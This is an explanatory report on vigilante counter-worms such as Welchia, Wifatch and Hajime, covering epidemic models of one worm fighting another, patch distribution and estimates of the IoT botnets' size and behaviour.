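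Griffith also noticed that an administrator could remove Welchia by setting the clock to 2004, restarting, deleting the leftover file and setting the clock back. However, Ször reports that many worms have bugs in their end-date code and never stop, and that other people often release altered copies with the limit removed.

### The case for Welchia

Welchia's defenders can argue that it could reach machines whose owners would do nothing. Millions of people downloaded Microsoft's removal tool, but Blaster continued almost as before because the remaining owners did not know about the infection or did not care. Their machines were in real danger, since attackers were using the same flaw to install SDBot, a program that gave them remote control. For an owner who would never have installed the patch, getting it may have been worth one unexpected restart.

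Some owners probably did gain in this way, but Welchia harmed other people. The Navy, which had kept Blaster out and was about to install the patch, lost the normal use of much of its network for up to two days. Schneier's externality applies here as well, because a neglected machine still harmed strangers after Welchia patched it. The machine went on pinging hundreds of thousands of addresses, and if Van Dussen's estimate is right, 70–80% of such machines were still infected at the end of the year.

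Welchia also made no distinction between neglected computers and those whose owners had a reason to wait. A patch can break other programs, so the Navy was testing this one. The captain in charge later wished that the Navy had installed it two days sooner, so waiting turned out to be a mistake. But his staff could have tested the patch, chosen a quiet hour to install it and dealt with any failures, whereas Welchia did none of this for the machines it patched.

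The insurer's incident team had both worms on its network, the authority to decide, and too few people for the work, so it was better placed than almost anyone to use Welchia against Blaster. The team briefly discussed letting Welchia run until it had removed Blaster, but decided against it because of the traffic Welchia generated and because someone would still have had to clean Welchia off every machine afterwards.

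Several of the harms Welchia caused are on record, but its benefit is only a plausible guess because there is no reliable count of the machines it patched that nobody else would have patched. Such a count could change this assessment.

### Welchia.B

A second version appeared about six weeks after the first expired. On 12 February, Virus Bulletin's *More core wars* (2004) reported that Welchia.B removed MyDoom.A, an email worm that had spread very widely that winter, and downloaded Microsoft patches. Virus Bulletin expected the new version to receive the same "misplaced accolades" as the original. MyDoom.A's author had programmed it to stop spreading on the day of the report, although infected machines still needed cleaning.

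Patching was also less effective against MyDoom than against Blaster. Blaster came in through the RPC flaw, so a machine with the right patch could not catch it again. MyDoom arrived as an email attachment, which users could still open after a Windows service was patched.

Welchia.B had an end date too. F-Secure's *Welchi.B* reports that it removed itself whenever the computer's clock showed June, so a machine switched off all month would again have stayed infected. *W32.Welchia.C.Worm* describes a somewhat better limit in the next variant, which stopped on 1 June 2004 or after 120 days, whichever came first.

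The new version could also exploit four flaws, two more than the original, according to Ullrich's SANS Institute bulletin *Nachia B Worm, Microsoft XML*. He estimated that within about two days, some 70,000 additional machines were scanning the internet on two of the ports that Welchia.B attacked.

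## Mathematical models of one worm fighting another

Nobody counted the machines that Welchia saved, and the August 2003 outbreak can't be repeated without it for comparison. Equations borrowed from the study of infectious disease can give a rough idea of what a counter-worm could achieve. The results range from almost no machines saved to almost all of them, depending mostly on how late the counter-worm starts and whether it can enter machines that the first worm has already infected.

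### Clean, infected and protected machines

The model assumes a fixed population of machines that all have the same flaw. Let S be the share that is still clean, I the share infected by the worm and C the share held by the counter-worm, so that S + I + C = 1. The worm's spreading rate, β, is the number of machines that one infected machine would infect per unit of time if all the others were clean. The counter-worm's rate is γ. As the population fills up, more probes land on machines that are already taken, so each infected machine infects only βS others per unit of time, and together they add βSI to the infected share. A prime marks a rate of change, so I' is the rate at which the infected share grows.

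Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *white worms don't work*, simulated a worm spreading among 300,000 vulnerable machines scattered across the internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses, with each copy probing 200 addresses a second. About one probe in 14,300 finds a vulnerable machine, so each copy finds one every 72 seconds, and infections at first double about every 50 seconds.

The equations assume that worms probe at random and can reach every machine equally well. They also leave out chance, which matters while there are only a few copies of a worm.

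### A counter-worm that protects only clean machines

Suppose that each worm closes the hole behind it, so that neither can enter a machine the other holds. They then compete only for clean machines:

I' = βSI

C' = γSC

Each infected machine produces new infections at the rate βS, and each protected machine produces new protected ones at the rate γS. If the two worms are equally fast (β = γ), both shares grow by the same percentage at every moment, and the ratio I/C never changes. The contest ends when no clean machines are left. If the shares at the counter-worm's release were I0 and C0, the final infected share is

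I0 / (I0 + C0)

If 1,000 of a million machines are infected and 10 are protected when the counter-worm is released, the worm ends up with 1,000/1,010 of the population, or 99%, even though 99.9% of the machines were still clean then.

A worm can build a head start of that size within hours. Growing from 10 machines to 1,000 takes between six and seven doublings, or one hour at Blaster's early pace and a little over eight hours at Mirai's.

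Weaver and Ellis found the same effect. They released an equally fast counter-worm from a single machine once the worm had infected a set fraction of the population, and ran each simulation 100 times. The counter-worm made no noticeable difference when that fraction was 0.1% or more, and protected less than 3% of the population in the median run when it was 0.01%, or 30 machines. The formula gives an average of 1 in 31, or 3.2%, and the median should be a little lower because a single copy whose first probes fail never catches up. Two worms released together would each get half the machines on average, but if each starts with one copy, chance has such a large effect that every split from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

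In this simulation the worm reaches 30 machines in about four minutes, so a program would have to detect it and release the counter-worm without waiting for a person. Weaver and Ellis point out that the best worm detectors of the time raised slightly more than one false alarm a day. A counter-worm tied to such a detector would regularly attack the internet when there was no worm to fight.

The result changes a great deal if the counter-worm is faster. In general, C/C0 = (I/I0)^(γ/β). With the same 1,000 infected and 10 protected machines in a population of a million, a counter-worm twice as fast leaves 27% infected, and one three times as fast leaves about 5%. Weaver and Ellis reject this solution because the attacker can use any trick that would make the counter-worm faster, such as a prepared list of targets. That is true of a skilled attacker, but many real worms were slow because their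 authors designed the scanning badly, and a defender could have outpaced them.

### A counter-worm that takes over infected machines

Now suppose that the counter-worm can also enter infected machines, remove the worm and close the hole. The worm still gains βSI but loses γIC:

I' = I(βS − γC)

The counter-worm gains γSC from clean machines and γIC from infected ones. Since S + I = 1 − C, this comes to

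C' = γC(1 − C)

The first worm drops out of the counter-worm's equation because clean and infected machines are equally good targets, so the counter-worm spreads as it would if the first worm were absent. The ratio C/(1 − C) grows by a factor of e in each unit of 1/γ. If the counter-worm starts on 10 machines in a million, the ratio must grow about 100,000-fold for it to reach half the population, which takes ln 100,000, or about 11.5 units. That is two and a half hours at Blaster's initial speed and 21 hours at Mirai's speed.

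Infections rise as long as βS is greater than γC, peak when the two are equal, and then fall towards zero. A head start no longer decides who wins, but it does decide how bad things get first. If the two worms are equally fast and both start small, the ratio I/C falls in exact proportion to S. Writing h for the head start I0/C0 and m for √(1 + h), this gives two results:

- the peak infected share is (m − 1)/(m + 1);
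- the share infected at some time is 1 − ln(1 + h)/h.

With no head start (h = 1), infections peak at 17% of machines, and the worm infects 31% in total. When the worm starts with 1,000 machines and the counter-worm with 10, infections peak at 82%, and the worm infects 95% in total. The counter-worm eventually removes every infection, but by then the worm could have stolen passwords or launched an attack from nearly every machine.

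Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy, in *Modeling and Analysis of Worm Interactions (War of the Worms)*, studied this case, calling the worms "predator" and "prey". They simulated 1,000 vulnerable machines on a network with limited bandwidth. When both worms started together and scanned equally fast, the prey infected up to 35% of the machines, close to the 31% from the equations. When the predator scanned twice as fast, the figure was 2%. Doubling the predator's speed helped more than doubling its starting numbers, because extra speed helps throughout the contest, while extra machines only give it an initial advantage.

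In the same model, the infected share falls from the start only if γC0 is greater than βS0. If the two worms are equally fast, the counter-worm must already hold more machines than are still clean, so it would have to be widespread before the outbreak began.

The simulation assumes that the predator carries the patch inside itself, that the patch works immediately without a restart, and that the predator always recognises the prey. These assumptions favour the predator, and Welchia met none of them. The simulated predator had to start within half a second of the prey to keep total infections below 50%. That time is unrealistically short because every simulated probe reached a vulnerable machine.

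In *Encounter-based worms* (2007), the same two researchers applied the model to phones that infect one another over Bluetooth when their owners meet. More frequent meetings shortened the contest but did not change how many phones the prey infected, because they sped up both worms equally. The researchers also tested a predator that cleaned infected phones but did not protect clean ones, much as Cheese entered only servers that already had Lion's back door. Total infections were at least ten times as high as with a predator that did both, but removing the last of the prey took only about twice as long.

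The takeover case is weak because it assumes that the counter-worm can get into an infected machine. Weaver and Ellis report that attackers normally close the hole they used, and some close unrelated ones too, to keep rivals out. Some worms kept rivals out by accident, because the attack left the vulnerable program unable to respond to anyone else. The counter-worm would then need a hole that the attacker didn't know about, a flaw in the worm itself, or an attacker who didn't mind losing machines. Lion and Code Red left their victims open to other intruders, so a counter-worm could have taken those machines over. Mirai shut down the remote-login services it had come through, so the protect-only equations are a better model for a counter-worm against it.

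### Machines that restart

Neither case so far allows for restarts, which erase any worm that runs only in working memory. Suppose that machines restart at rate ρ and become clean but vulnerable again, and that neither worm can evict the other. Then

I' = I(βS − ρ)

C' = C(γS − ρ)

A worm grows only while new infections outpace restarts. This requires S, the fraction of clean machines, to be above ρ/β for the worm and above ρ/γ for the counter-worm. Whichever spreads faster keeps growing after S has fallen too low for the other, which slowly dies out. If the rates are equal, both survive in the ratio they had at the start, and together they infect 1 − ρ/β of the machines.

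The losing worm may take a long time to disappear. A counter-worm that spreads 10% slower than its rival shrinks at a tenth of the restart rate once the rival's numbers have levelled off. If machines restart once a month on average, the counter-worm loses half its machines about every seven months.

*Competing Epidemics on Graphs* (2021) cites the same winner-takes-all result for two infections that spread over one network, in which the stronger infection wipes out the other and they coexist only in the rare case of equal strength. Strength depends on how fast an infection gains and loses machines, so a counter-worm that survived restarts could beat a faster-spreading worm that did not, but it would also be harder for an owner to remove. The rule need not hold if the two spread by different routes, such as email and scanning. Ye (2021) proves in *Competitive epidemic networks with multiple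 survival-of-the-fittest outcomes* that on some pairs of networks either infection can win, depending on how many machines each has at the start.

A counter-worm that wins in this way protects machines only while it stays on them. If it reduces the worm to one machine in a million and then deletes itself without patching anything, every machine it held becomes vulnerable again by its next restart. Once they all are, a worm that doubles every 75 minutes, as Mirai did at first, can spread to nearly half of them in about a day.

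The table compares the three cases for a population of a million machines. When the counter-worm is released, it holds 10 machines and the worm has infected 1,000. In the last row, machines restart at a tenth of the worm's spreading rate.

| What the counter-worm can do | Infected share if it is as fast as the worm | Infected share if it is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Protect clean machines only | 99%, permanently | 27%, permanently |
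| Also take over infected machines | Peaks at 82%, then falls to zero | Peaks at 10%, then falls to zero |
| Protect clean machines until they restart | 89%, permanently | Zero in the end, but only while the counter-worm stays |

### Scanning traffic

If both worms scan at the same speed, the traffic they produce is proportional to I + C. Without restarts, each machine that leaves S stays in I or C, so traffic can only rise. When the counter-worm has removed the last infection, every vulnerable machine is still scanning. In Weaver and Ellis's population, that would mean 60 million probes a second until the counter-worm stopped. Welchia scanned more aggressively than Blaster, which made the traffic worse.

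The obvious way to make a counter-worm spread faster is to have it scan more, so the designs in the right-hand column of the table would also produce twice as much traffic per machine. Weaver and Ellis note that a counter-worm could limit its traffic when the network is congested, but it would then spread much more slowly than a worm that did not.

A predator worm can limit infections without extra traffic by choosing better addresses to probe. When Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy made only a tenth of the addresses valid and let the predator concentrate on its own part of the network, it held total infections to 2.2%. But when the prey also concentrated half its probes on its own part of the network, the predator could hold total infections to 80% at best. Their equations were also much less accurate here, missing the simulated totals by 36%.

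CRClean, a 2001 design, would have sent no probes of its own, only waited for infected servers to attack it. It can be modelled by assuming that an infected machine becomes protected when it probes a protected one. If S, I and C are the vulnerable, infected and protected machines, then I' = βI(S − C) and C' = βIC. The product of S and C stays constant, and infections peak when S and C are equal. Starting from 10 protected machines in a million, more than 99% of the population is infected at the peak.

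A defence that waits to be attacked needs very many machines at the start. Honeyd's *Disabling Worms With Honeypots* describes a simulation of decoy machines that detect attackers and could immunise them in return. About 262,000 decoys were enough to stop a worm that sent 50 probes a second if they went online within 20 minutes. After an hour, the worm had infected every vulnerable machine on the internet.

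*Models and Analysis of Active Worm Defense*, by Nicol and Liljenstam, is one of the few studies to treat traffic as a harm in itself. It compares defences that patch or isolate machines without their owners' knowledge, measuring the number of machines protected, the total bandwidth used by the worm and the defence, and the peak scanning rate. It proves that the defences can be ranked strictly by how well they fight a worm. Because of the legal and ethical problems, it suggests using them first on closed networks owned by a single company or government agency. The owner of such a network can give permission for every machine and is also affected by the traffic.

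### Spreading patches with permission

A patch can also spread between machines without breaking into them. In *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*, Shakkottai and Srikant compared a fixed set of patch servers with a peer-to-peer system in which every patched machine passes the patch on. Machines subscribe to the service, request the patch from one another, and check it against a digital fingerprint sent with the announcement. This differs from the takeover case only in that the patch is installed with permission, and the equations are the same.

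Researchers used figures for Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable servers and 1.8 new infections per infected server per hour. When a fixed set of servers delivered a total of about 14,000 patches an hour, a rate estimated from measurements of the real outbreak, infections peaked at 230,000 and took about 25 hours to clear. A peer-to-peer system that spread as fast as the worm, starting from 10 patched and 25 infected machines, cut the peak to 110,000 and the time to 14 hours. When the system spread twice as fast as the worm, infections peaked at 1,800 and were gone in a little over five hours. The peer-to-peer results come from equations alone, since nobody had built such a system.

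Fixed servers do badly because they deliver patches at a constant rate while the worm grows exponentially. Vojnovic and Ganesh (2005), in *On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches*, reach a similar conclusion with a model in which servers pass alerts to one another and then patch the machines near them. In this model, the number of machines eventually infected grows roughly exponentially with the ratio of the infection rate to the patching rate. They consider automatic patching feasible if something also limits how fast machines can scan. Slowing the worm lowers the ratio just as faster patching does, and an internet provider can slow the worm without entering anyone's machine.

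Filtering out the worm's traffic also leaves machines alone, but it has to be very widespread. Shakkottai and Srikant cite an earlier numerical comparison in which filtering matched a patching worm only when it covered 89% of the machines.

Weaver and Ellis argue that a patch-management system, which installs updates through a program already on each machine, is faster and safer than a counter-worm. It has a record of where its machines are, can keep connections to them open, and can send the same patch to all of them at once. This argument is convincing for a company network, where a counter-worm would add little. But someone must have installed the program beforehand. *Phagocytes* (Chen, Lua and colleagues, 2011) describes a design with the same requirement for file-sharing networks, in which members elect well-connected machines to watch the others, cut off infected ones and hand out signed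 patches. Neither system would reach a neglected camera whose maker has stopped supporting it.

An infected machine may also fail to install the patch. Shakkottai and Srikant assume that it will still download and install it, but Weaver and Ellis point out that malicious software often disables antivirus and other defensive programs. If the worm does this, the system can protect only clean machines, and the worm again keeps the ones it infected during its head start.

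### Counter-worms that expire or wait for the owner

Some recent models try to make the counter-worm more acceptable. Yamaguchi (2020), in *White-Hat Worm to Fight Malware and Its Evaluation by Agent-Oriented Petri Nets*, began with a simulation of Hajime against Mirai on a grid of 25 devices. Restarting devices, without Hajime, suppressed Mirai only if it was done immediately after infection. Adding Hajime, which blocked Mirai but could not remove it, cut Mirai's share by more than half, but the devices then carried Hajime instead.

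Yamaguchi's own design therefore deletes itself after a fixed lifespan and can take over devices infected with Mirai. It worked at any lifespan if takeovers nearly always succeeded, but the result depended on the lifespan if they seldom did. This agrees with the equations, in which a counter-worm that cannot evict its rival has to remain in place. But the simulation that tested lifespans began with 12 devices infected by Mirai and five by the counter-worm, which gave Mirai a far smaller head start than a real worm would have.

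A fixed lifespan can still leave too many copies of the counter-worm on the network. *Diffusion of White-Hat Botnet Using Lifespan with Controllable Ripple Effect* (Bin Ahmadon and Yamaguchi, 2023) describes a variable lifespan, where a copy lives longer when it meets an infected device and dies sooner when it meets another copy of itself. In the paper's simulations, this cut the number of copies by around 80%, depending on the settings.

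Bonacina, Echegoyen and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics in rotten apples*, modelled a counter-worm that enters a device and at first only prompts the owner to install an update. If the owner agrees, the device is safe and the counter-worm is gone. If not, the counter-worm eventually becomes active, uses the device to spread, and forces the update. The malicious worm can still infect the device until the update closes the security hole. In the model, both worms spread at the same rate.

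The outcome depends mainly on how soon the counter-worm becomes active compared with how soon owners respond. A dormant copy does not spread, so if most owners respond quickly, they protect their own devices but remove the counter-worm before it reaches anyone else. Other owners then never receive the request, and in some simulations the botnet survived indefinitely. If owners respond slowly and the counter-worm also waits, the botnet can infect almost every device before the counter-worm catches up. Bonacina and colleagues conclude that something has to act very quickly, so a counter-worm cannot wait long for owners to respond.

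The outcome also depended on how the devices were connected. When every device could reach every other, the counter-worm wiped out the botnet under a wide range of settings. On a network where a few devices had many more links than the rest, over 20% of devices were still infected after the counter-worm had disappeared. That figure may be unreliable, because the stated exponent for the distribution of links is 10, which makes well-connected devices extremely rare. If the minimum was one link, about 99.9% of devices would have had only one, and the counter-worm could not have reached most of them from any starting point. The first network is a better model for a worm that scans the whole internet, as Mirai did, while the second may be a better model for one that spreads between devices inside homes and offices.

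The model also omits updates that fail or break the device. Every forced update in it works and closes the hole permanently, so the owner loses only the choice of whether to update. Welchia's record gives little reason to expect forced updates to work so reliably.

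## Wifatch and Hajime, worms that guard the devices they infect

A counter-worm that cannot repair a machine permanently has to stay on it to keep other worms out. This is usually the case with home routers, cameras and video recorders, because a worm can seldom update their firmware. The worms Wifatch and Hajime each took over tens of thousands of these devices and guarded them this way. Both worms also gave their anonymous authors control over the infected devices.

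### Wifatch

In November 2014 an independent researcher noticed processes on his home router that didn't belong to its software. They came from a program that had joined the router to a peer-to-peer botnet. Symantec (2015) named the program Linux.Wifatch and watched its network for several months without seeing it do anything malicious.

Wifatch got into most devices over Telnet, by trying weak or factory-set passwords. It then removed any malware it recognised and shut down the Telnet service, leaving a message with instructions to change the password and update the firmware. Most people with a home router never use Telnet, so few owners are likely to have read the message.

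Wifatch treated Dahua's video recorders differently, setting them to restart every week. Symantec guessed that Wifatch's developers could not defend these recorders properly and had settled for clearing the memory regularly. The restarts can't have kept the recorders clean for long, because in laboratory tests by Çetin and colleagues, most devices caught Mirai again within an hour of a restart.

Infected devices passed updates to one another. Wifatch also contained general-purpose back doors that let its authors run commands on any infected device, but it accepted only commands that carried their digital signature. They had made little effort to hide any of this. The code was compressed but not disguised, and it still contained debugging messages.

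Symantec estimated the network at tens of thousands of devices. In February 2016, The Hacker News (2016) put it at around 70,000, citing Symantec, and reported that the worm's authors were still adding tools to remove other malware. By comparison, a spokesperson for Lizard Squad, a group that ran attacks for hire, claimed a botnet of 120,000 to 150,000 devices.

### The White Team explains itself

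Wifatch's developers, the self-named White Team, published much of its code in October 2015, along with answers to questions they expected. A Symantec researcher confirmed that the code was genuine, according to SecurityWeek's *Developers of Mysterious Wifatch Malware Come Forward*. The team withheld the infection code, the signing key and some of the command system, which made it harder for anyone to release a copy.

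Wifatch's developers said they had written it to learn, to understand, for fun and for everyone's security. They felt bad about using other people's devices, but argued that the benefits of removing other malware outweighed the intrusion. These benefits included saving bandwidth and electricity and preventing password theft, though they gave no figures. Their argument is plausible for a router that was already mining bitcoin for a criminal, but weaker for one that was clean when Wifatch infected it.

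The White Team also agreed that ethical software should ask before acting, and admitted that Wifatch was "only half way there" by this standard. When asked whether owners should trust them, they answered "Of course not", explaining that somebody might steal the signing key or, more likely, find a bug that let anyone in.

The White Team's main defence was that Wifatch used only well-known passwords, so it entered only devices that anybody else could have entered. This is a good defence of the break-in, but it doesn't address the risk that followed. A criminal who obtained the White Team's key could have commanded all 70,000 devices at once, instead of having to find and enter them one at a time in competition with other criminals.

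There is little reason to doubt the worm writers' motives. Trend Micro's *Uncleanable and Unkillable*, a later review of peer-to-peer botnets, found no link to criminals and no plan to make money. It traced the idea to Carna, a 2012 botnet whose anonymous creators used about 420,000 devices to survey the internet.

### How Hajime enters a device and takes orders

In October 2016, Sam Edwards and Ioannis Profetis of Rapidity Networks set up honeypots to catch Mirai, whose source code had just come out. On 5 October they caught a different worm that broke in almost the same way. They named it Hajime, Japanese for "beginning", because Mirai means "future" (Edwards and Profetis, *Hajime*, 2016). A date stored in the program suggests its author released it around 26 September, a few days before Mirai's code became public.

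An infection proceeds in five steps:

1. An infected device tries random internet addresses until it finds one that accepts Telnet connections.
2. It tries a list of factory passwords. The first version had 12 username and password pairs, and by April 2017 Hajime had Mirai's whole list plus two more.
3. Once logged in, it works out what kind of processor the new device has and sends it a tiny program, 484 bytes long in the sample that Edwards and Profetis took apart.
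4. The tiny program connects back to the attacking device and fetches Hajime's main program.
5. The main program finds other infected devices through BitTorrent's public directory and downloads the current settings and a scanning module from them. The new device then starts looking for victims.

Mirai needed its operator's loader to install each new copy, whereas devices infected with Hajime spread the worm themselves. Much of the scanning code came from the program behind Lizard Squad's attack service.

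The first version of Hajime had serious flaws. Its files had room for what looked like a digital signature, but the program did not check it. A programming mistake also made every device use the same encryption key. Radware's *Hajime*, a 2017 analysis by a company that sells protection against such attacks, reports that the worm's author corrected the encryption after Edwards and Profetis published their findings. Radware told reporters that an outsider could have used the flaw to take control of the botnet. Symantec observed that the researchers' report had in effect given the author free quality assurance. The author also adopted the name the researchers had chosen.

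Hajime blocks four ports on each device it enters. Port 23 is the standard port for Telnet, and some devices also offer Telnet on port 5358. Internet providers use the other two, 7547 and 5555, to manage their customers' routers remotely. The Mirai variant that knocked out Deutsche Telekom's routers attacked through port 7547, so blocking it closed off a route that criminals were using.

But Hajime also deletes the firewall rules that let the provider's management servers through. Radware pointed out that the provider then loses control of the router, and so may be unable to send a permanent repair. Hajime also opens other ports for its own traffic, and can send a home gateway a request to let outside connections reach a device behind it.

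Researchers found only a spreading module in Hajime, and none for attacking websites or stealing data. About every ten minutes, the worm displayed a signed message on the device's terminal that began "Just a white hat, securing some systems." (A white hat is a hacker with good intentions.) Almost nobody has a terminal open on a security camera, so the author was probably writing for researchers. Unlike Wifatch's message, Hajime's contained no advice for owners about passwords or firmware.

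### Why a restart undoes the protection

Hajime at first kept itself and its port blocks in working memory, so a restart erased both, as it did Mirai. The next worm to find the device could then infect it. Symantec expected such devices to pass from one botnet to another until somebody installed better firmware. A worm can't easily install it on millions of devices, because the procedure differs by model and sometimes requires physical access.

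Hajime accounted for nearly half of the IoT botnet activity in Radware's honeypots in early 2017. If real devices were attacked in the same proportions, Hajime would have infected a newly restarted device about half the time, and a criminal botnet would have infected it the rest of the time. That split resembles the coexistence that the equations predict for two equally fast worms on machines that restart.

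Herwig and colleagues measured how long infections lasted by recording the cryptographic key that each copy of Hajime generates when it starts. In a ten-day period in March 2018, the median infection lasted 5.6 hours, and only 18% lasted more than a day. Restarts can't fully explain why infections were so short. Infections in the United States were generally shorter than those in Brazil or India, even though earlier research had found that home routers restart about once a month in rich countries and about once a day in developing ones.

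On 26 March 2018, the author released an update that let Hajime restart after a reboot on devices with the most commonly infected type of processor. This made the protection last longer, but owners could no longer remove the worm from those devices by rebooting, which had been the easiest way. Later measurements of Hajime's keys can't show how well the update worked, because a copy that restarts probably generates a new key.

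### Counting the devices

Published estimates of Hajime's size differ by a factor of more than 100. In April 2017 Symantec estimated tens of thousands of infected devices, while the security company Kaspersky's *Hajime, the mysterious evolving botnet* reported almost 300,000.

| Source | Date | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Profetis | October 2016 | Attacks on honeypots, scaled up to the whole internet | 130,000–185,000 |
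| Symantec | April 2017 | "Modest" estimate of the peer-to-peer network | Tens of thousands |
| Radware | April 2017 | Addresses that attacked honeypots over five weeks or supplied the malware | Nearly 19,000 |
| Securelist | April 2017 | Addresses that attacked a honeypot in 24 hours | 2,540 |
| Securelist | April 2017 | Addresses that offered Hajime's settings file to others | 15,888 |
| Securelist | April 2017 | Addresses that requested the settings file | 297,499 |
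| Herwig and colleagues | January–May 2018 | Keys of devices that answered within a 20-minute period | About 40,000, with a peak of 95,746 |

Edwards and Profetis estimated Hajime's size from the 70 to 100 attacks that each of their honeypots received per day. Hajime scanned about 86% of all internet addresses, so if each of those addresses received as many attacks, the botnet was making 260 to 370 billion attempts a day. They divided this total by two million, the most attempts they assumed one device could make in a day. If devices could make four million, the estimate would be half as large.

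Securelist's three figures come from the same investigation but from different methods. A honeypot records only the devices that attack it, and BitTorrent's directory returns only some of the devices that offer a file. For the largest figure, the researchers placed their own computer at the point in the directory where Hajime's devices looked for the settings file, so nearly all of them contacted it. This method was the most complete, but its total covered the whole research period, and a device whose address changed in that time could be counted more than once.

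In the later study, Herwig and colleagues saw 5.4 million different addresses in four months, or about 43,000 new ones a day, but only about 35,000 in a typical 20-minute period. At that rate, a running total would pass 297,000 in about six days. Both April 2017 estimates could therefore be right, if tens of thousands of devices were infected at any moment and hundreds of thousands of addresses appeared over a week or so.

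Herwig and colleagues looked up Hajime's files every 16 minutes and tried to connect to each device they found to collect its key. Counting keys avoids the errors that arise when devices share an IP address or use more than one. In South Korea about 20 devices shared each address, and in Brazil a device used an average of 1.3 addresses in ten days. Over long periods, however, counting keys overstates the number of devices, because every restart or update of the main program creates a new key. The study collected 10.5 million keys. The 20-minute figures are the best available, though they are probably a little low because they leave out devices that the researchers couldn't connect to.

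Antonakakis and colleagues dropped a Mirai device from their count after 20 minutes of silence, so the two studies are roughly comparable. Hajime usually had 40,000 devices in early 2018, well below the 100,000 that Mirai still had in February 2017.

Which country ranked first also depended on how each study counted infections. About half of the keys came from Brazil, but Iran had the most addresses in Securelist's largest count, with 20%, and Vietnam led in both Kaspersky's and Radware's honeypots. Some of the difference reflects real change, because the studies were a year apart and the worm's author kept adding ways to break into different devices.

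### New exploits and overnight updates

On 24 March 2018 the author added an attack on routers made by the Latvian company MikroTik, using a technique from a leaked collection of CIA hacking tools. The botnet grew from about 43,000 devices in the hour before midnight to 71,000 in the hour after it, and to 93,000 a day later. In Russia the number rose from roughly 500 to 3,700 in five hours, and to almost 6,000 in the next five.

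An internet-wide survey identified 0.8% of Hajime's devices as MikroTik products the day before the change and 80% the day after. The second figure is probably too high for the whole botnet, which had only about doubled in size, because the survey could not identify many of the other devices. Before the change, video recorders had been the most common infected devices in Kaspersky's honeypot data, followed by cameras and routers.

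On 8 May the author added another attack, this time on home fibre-optic routers, ten days after a security firm published the flaws. The botnet reached its recorded peak 31 hours later.

The White Team's defence does not cover these attacks. Wifatch entered devices that anyone could have entered by guessing a weak password, but Hajime could now enter routers whose owners had chosen a strong one. Those owners had not installed the latest firmware, but ten days is very little time to learn of a flaw and fix it, even if the manufacturer has a fix ready.

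Updates spread almost as quickly. The devices checked for new files at midnight GMT, so nearly all of them switched to a new main program within about a day. New scanning modules took longer to replace the old ones, but the author could speed this up by releasing a new main program as well.

### Was Hajime's author a white hat?

The best evidence for the author's claim is how long the botnet went without attacking anyone. Edwards and Profetis had expected the author to rent it out for denial-of-service attacks, which was already a profitable business. Herwig and colleagues had recorded no attack by early 2019. *P2P Botnets*, published in late 2022 by the Chinese security laboratory 360 Netlab, still described a program that mainly spread itself. An ordinary criminal is unlikely to have run a botnet for six years without trying to make money from it.

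Examining Hajime's code is less conclusive, because Hajime downloads its modules and a harmless copy could receive an attack module the next day. Researchers could watch for attack modules, since any module meant for the whole botnet had to be available to every device. Between 18 March and 31 May 2018, Herwig and colleagues collected 47 new modules, all versions of the main program or the scanner. But Symantec found that the author could open a command line on any infected device at any time. Someone with this access could have spied through one camera or explored one company's network without distributing a module for researchers to find.

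Pascal Geenens of Radware asked why a well-meaning author would keep control of the devices when Hajime could have blocked the ports and left, or made the blocks survive a restart. Both choices could be innocent, since a worm that left immediately could not have gone on to protect other devices, and permanent changes could have broken some devices. A white hat's decision to delete the provider's management rules is harder to explain, because Hajime could have kept them and blocked everyone else.

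The author was probably not planning an ordinary criminal business. Outsiders can't establish much more than that, and device owners could not hold the author to the promise.

### One signing key

Anyone who holds Hajime's secret signing key can control every infected device. The devices have no way to distinguish the original author from someone who stole or bought the key, and a new holder may not share the author's good intentions. A thief could also send out a new main program that accepted a different key, which would lock the author out of the botnet.

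In Mirai's attack on Krebs's website, each device sent about three megabits per second. At that rate, Hajime's 95,000 devices at its peak could have produced nearly 300 gigabits per second, almost half the size of that attack. Geenens also suggested that a keyholder could watch video from the cameras, search the internet for newly announced flaws, or brick every infected device in a chosen city.

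If the key were lost, the worm would keep spreading, but nobody could fix a fault in it or order it to stop.

Outsiders would also struggle to stop Hajime, and Herwig and colleagues found no satisfactory way to do it. They considered having BitTorrent's software refuse the lookups that Hajime uses, but Hajime's author could then switch to lookups that belonged to other people's files and get those refused as well. Filling the part of BitTorrent's directory that Hajime uses with fake participants might cut it off, but would somewhat disrupt BitTorrent's ordinary users. Blocking the addresses of infected devices would also cut off uninfected people who share those addresses.

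Mozi is a criminal botnet that also used BitTorrent's directory. In late 2023 an unknown keyholder, possibly Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities, sent its devices a program that removed the original infection and stopped all network activity. Yet *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day in 2025, compared with about 17,000 in a 2022 study. The surviving copies were still spreading through the same security holes, apparently with nobody maintaining them. A keyholder who wanted to end Hajime might therefore not succeed.

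### Whether Hajime reduced Mirai

Mirai lost at least 100,000 devices between late 2016 and the end of February 2017, while Hajime was spreading. Hajime may have contributed to the decline, because the two worms used many of the same passwords and Hajime blocked the ports through which Mirai entered.

Hajime was probably not the main cause of Mirai's decline. If it held about 40,000 devices at a time, as it did in early 2018, it directly kept at most that many from Mirai, far fewer than Mirai had lost. The comparison is rough because we have no equally good count of Hajime for that winter. The devices Hajime held also couldn't spread Mirai, which would have slowed Mirai further.

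Herwig and colleagues compared how Hajime and Mirai used one router flaw, the one behind the Deutsche Telekom incident. When either worm attacked a router without the flaw, the router could mistake the attack for the name of a time server and try to look it up. Some of these lookups reached a central internet directory server that the researchers monitored. Of the 125 million attempts they recorded between November 2016 and April 2018, 97% came from Hajime and 3% from Mirai.

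Hajime was therefore much more active in attacking this flaw, but the figures count failed attempts on routers that were already safe. They don't show how many vulnerable routers Hajime reached before Mirai did. A better test would compare Mirai infections on similar networks where Hajime was common and where it was rare.

Hajime was still running in late 2022. 360 Netlab joined its peer-to-peer network and recorded the addresses of other members. The daily count stayed fairly steady for three months, and Iran had the most infections. Hajime was larger than Mozi, with more than 17,000 devices a day if Netlab's figures are comparable with those in the 2022 study of Mozi. It is uncertain whether Hajime has survived to 2026, though such a botnet can outlast its operators, as Mozi did.

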